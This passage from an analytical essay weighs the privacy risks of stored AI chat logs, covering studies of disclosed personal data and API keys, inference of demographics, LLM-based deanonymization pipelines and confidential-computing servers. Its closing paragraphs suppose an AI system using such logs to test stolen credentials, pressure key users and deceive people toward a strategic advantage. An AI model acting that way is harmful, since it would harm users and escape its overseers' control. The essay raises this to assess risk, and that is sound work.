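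Studies of transcripts come closer to measuring disclosure. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of what real users told commercial GPT models. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, and about 6% concerned money. The true share of messages with personal information is probably lower, because Zaman and Garimella instructed the model to assume that whatever users asked about was about them, so a general question about loans could count as a disclosure.

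*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found health information in 21.3% of conversations from what appears to be the same group of volunteers, though its definition included diet, exercise and sleep. It rated 3.6% of all conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they revealed a stigmatised condition or a precise location.

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, studied chats that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. Conversations of more than 15,000 characters posed a privacy risk 2.5 times as often as short ones. In longer conversations, 60% of disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, so people may become less careful as they go on. People may also avoid publicly sharing their most sensitive chats, in which case stored logs would pose a greater privacy risk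 than this sample suggests.

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, looked for something much narrower, secrets such as API keys in conversations about code.

| Study | Material | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million donated messages | Any of 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 donated conversations | Personal health information | 21.3% of conversations |
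| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 publicly shared conversations | Private data that posed a risk | 8% of conversations |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 82,843 WildChat conversations containing code | Secrets supplied by the user | 0.1% of conversations |

The shares differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Conversations often contain personal details but rarely contain text that would let a stranger into an account.

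### A thousand passwords, but not a chosen one

Khanmohammadi and colleagues started with 837,989 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and kept those in which ChatGPT had written code. A search for text resembling a key found 1,380 conversations. A classifier then filtered out placeholders such as "insert_your_key", leaving 209 conversations. The researchers read these and found real secrets in 111. In 84 of those, the user had supplied secrets. Some users had pasted the same key repeatedly, so there were only 34 different keys.

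That is about four keys per 100,000 WildChat conversations. The search would have missed many ordinary passwords and anything in a chat without code. It also covered people who had agreed to publication and may have been more careful than usual.

If a quarter of the keys worked, one conversation in 100,000 would contain a usable credential. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain 1,000:

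100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000

Technical users could raise the number. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) records sessions with an agent for security work. One user pasted keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub into a single prompt. In 1,758 sessions, or 0.76% of the total, users pasted details of real systems, such as internal hostnames. These users are far from typical, but companies increasingly give coding agents the same kind of access.

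A thousand working credentials would be very useful to a criminal. Many might open only a hobby project, but one could open a company's cloud account and lead to its other systems. Old chats could be useful too, because the credentials in them may still work. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Meli and colleagues that many secrets exposed in public GitHub code still worked long afterwards.

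That finding also shows that a log store would add to the sources attackers already have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, found some in a public dataset.

The holder also could not choose whose credentials they got. Suppose an intruder wants the password to Bramwick's trial database. If 20 employees know it, and each independently has a 1% chance of having pasted it into a stored chat, the chance that the log store contains it is

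1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance that the logs contain a particular password is about 2% if only two employees know it, and zero if nobody has typed it, however many conversations the developer keeps. Whoever held the logs would have a thousand passwords that users happened to type, but might not have the one they needed.

A developer could replace these guesses with a count by scanning its logs for keys in recognisable formats and asking the services that issued them how many still work. The services could then cancel the exposed keys, which would make the logs less valuable to a thief.

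### Guessing what users did not say

Someone who holds a person's whole chat history can also infer things the person never stated. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 of their volunteers. They removed messages in which the volunteers described their own age, gender or background, then used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to guess each volunteer's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

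They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's guesses of a group that were right) and recall R (the share of that group's members it recognised):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The scores in the table are averages over the groups, weighted by size.

| What the model guessed | F1 from always choosing the largest group | Model's F1 | Worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | Recognised 53% of Pakistani users |
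| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | Recognised 50% of women |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | Recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

When the model correctly guessed a user's country or gender, the first 5% of their messages was usually enough. Some guesses were easy, because someone who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian in a group like this. In other cases the model relied on stereotypes, tending to treat technical questions as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that they were American. A stronger model might do better, but its guesses would still be uncertain, and a holder who acted on them would often be wrong about the people who fit the stereotypes least.

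Chat histories were also about as revealing as older kinds of data when Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian volunteers. ChatGPT histories were best for guessing age, education and voting preference, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income.

### Putting a name to a text

A developer usually has the user's email address, so it doesn't need to work out who wrote a chat. Identifying the writer from the text matters more to someone who receives chats without account details, such as a contractor or the lawyers in a lawsuit. These people would have the conversations themselves, whereas Annamalai and colleagues had to recover details from published clusters.

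In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

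They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists for Anthropic, which are closer to assistant chats. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline whose early steps resemble Clio's. A model summarises what each person has revealed, and embeddings find the 100 most similar candidates. Another model picks the most likely candidate, and a stronger one checks the match and gives a confidence score. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the pipeline found 45.1% of the matches when the researchers set it to be right 99% of the time. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an older method without language models found 0.1%.

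These people were probably easier to identify than most, because they had openly linked their accounts. Lermen and colleagues therefore also split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles, with a one-year gap between them. With 10,000 candidates, the pipeline still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. A developer could use the same method to look for a banned user who had returned under a different name and email address. But a new account would have much less text than these profiles, and the user might write about different subjects.

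False matches become a bigger problem when most people being searched for are not in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues give this formula, with simpler letters here:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of people who really have a match in the data. T is the share of those people whom the method matches correctly, W is the share it matches wrongly, and F is the share of people without a match to whom it assigns one anyway. Suppose T is 50%, W is 5% and F is 1%. If everyone has a match, 91% of the method's answers are right. If only one person in 100 has a match, about 32% are.

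Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. That precision requires a false-alarm rate (F) of about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 5,000 tests, F could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the method's answers would be right. The method is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to think the person is in the data.

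### What never reaches the logs

People who use no assistant would appear in the logs only when someone else mentions them, as the brother who stopped taking his medication did. Other people divide their conversations between companies. If an assistant has a 30% share of users, and the two sides of a negotiation choose their assistants independently, there is only a 9% chance that both use it, so the holder of that company's logs would usually see one side or neither.

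People can also run open-weight models on their own computers and send nothing to the developer, so the logs would not include those conversations. Business traffic is harder to obtain because developers often keep it only briefly or, under zero data retention, not at all.

These gaps tend to cover the most valuable secrets, because the organisations with those secrets have the most reason to pay for such protections or to ban outside assistants. However, they cannot stop every employee from using a personal account, as the Bramwick employee did.

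The information that does reach the logs may also mislead. A user describing an argument with a colleague gives one side of it. Chats contain fiction, role-play and homework questions written in the first person, and a model can record a passing remark as a fact. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A holder who read only the memories might believe that someone had an illness they had only asked about.

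Facts in the logs also lose value over time, as the news of Bramwick's trial would once the company announced it. If owners change a tenth of the passwords that still work each month, only about 280 of an original 1,000 will work after a year. A stolen copy of the logs would therefore lose value faster than continuing access to them.

### Servers whose operator cannot read the text

Encryption normally protects a message on its way to a server and in storage, but the server has to decrypt the message to run a model on it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024), Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute (both 2025) are designed to prevent the operator from reading the text even then. Apple built its system for requests too demanding for the user's device, Meta for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google initially for features on its Pixel phones.

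In outline, the user's device first checks what software the server is running. Hardware in the server signs a fingerprint of that software, a step called attestation, and the device confirms that the fingerprint belongs to an approved version. The device then encrypts the user's request so that only a server running approved software can decrypt it. An outside company relays the request, so the operator does not see the user's internet address.

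The server then runs the model in an environment designed to prevent administrators from reading its memory, returns the encrypted answer, and discards the text. Even an agent with an administrator's permissions should find no transcript.

Users still have to trust that the hardware isolates the text properly and that nobody has obtained the keys it uses to sign fingerprints. The approved software must discard the text, which outsiders can check only if the company lets them inspect the software. Someone with physical access to the server might find another way to get the text. Users also have to trust the app on their own device, which handles the text before encryption and is often written by the same company. If the app saves a copy to an ordinary account, the protection on the server does little to keep the text private.

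The design also makes it harder for the company to detect misuse. An operator that never sees the text could not compare conversations from many accounts, which is how Anthropic found the spam network. Automated checks inside the protected environment could send alerts without the text, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does, but investigators would have less evidence for verifying them.

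### Three kinds of advantage

The evidence is strongest for the power the logs would give their holder over individuals and small companies. At Zaman and Hoque's rate of 3.6%, 100 million conversations would include 3.6 million high-risk ones, although their volunteers do not represent all users. With the account details attached, the holder could find a particular user, read what they had confided, and use it for blackmail or impersonation. If one conversation in a million contained unpublished news that would move a share price, 100 million conversations would include 100 with such news, and the holder could trade on whatever turned out to be true. Gaps in coverage would protect only the people missing from the logs.

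The holder could also learn a great deal about populations from the logs, such as which illnesses people are worried about or which skills they are trying to learn. Systems like Clio already provide much of this without anyone reading the transcripts. Wrong inferences about users can also distort these findings. Given the error rates in Zaman and Garimella's study, a count based on the model's guesses would have put women at about 22% of the volunteers, when the true figure was 34%. An analyst could correct for this with survey data, but the logs would still leave out people who never use an assistant.

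The logs alone would probably not give their holder a decisive strategic advantage, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that means a lead large enough to take control of the world. None of the studies here measures anything close to this. The best comparison is with search companies, which have held similarly revealing data about their users for more than two decades. That data has helped them sell advertising, but it has not given any of them control over governments or each other.

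An AI system might make much better use of the same data. It could test a thousand credentials at once, or find the few users who run important systems and put pressure on them. This is a reasonable concern, because a single password can matter more than a million ordinary chats. But a system able to do all this could also search public code, steal credentials elsewhere and deceive people directly, so the logs would speed up an attack more than they would make it possible. They would be decisive only if they gave access to something like a rival developer's model weights or a country's power grid, and no developer has published a count of what the credentials in its logs would open.
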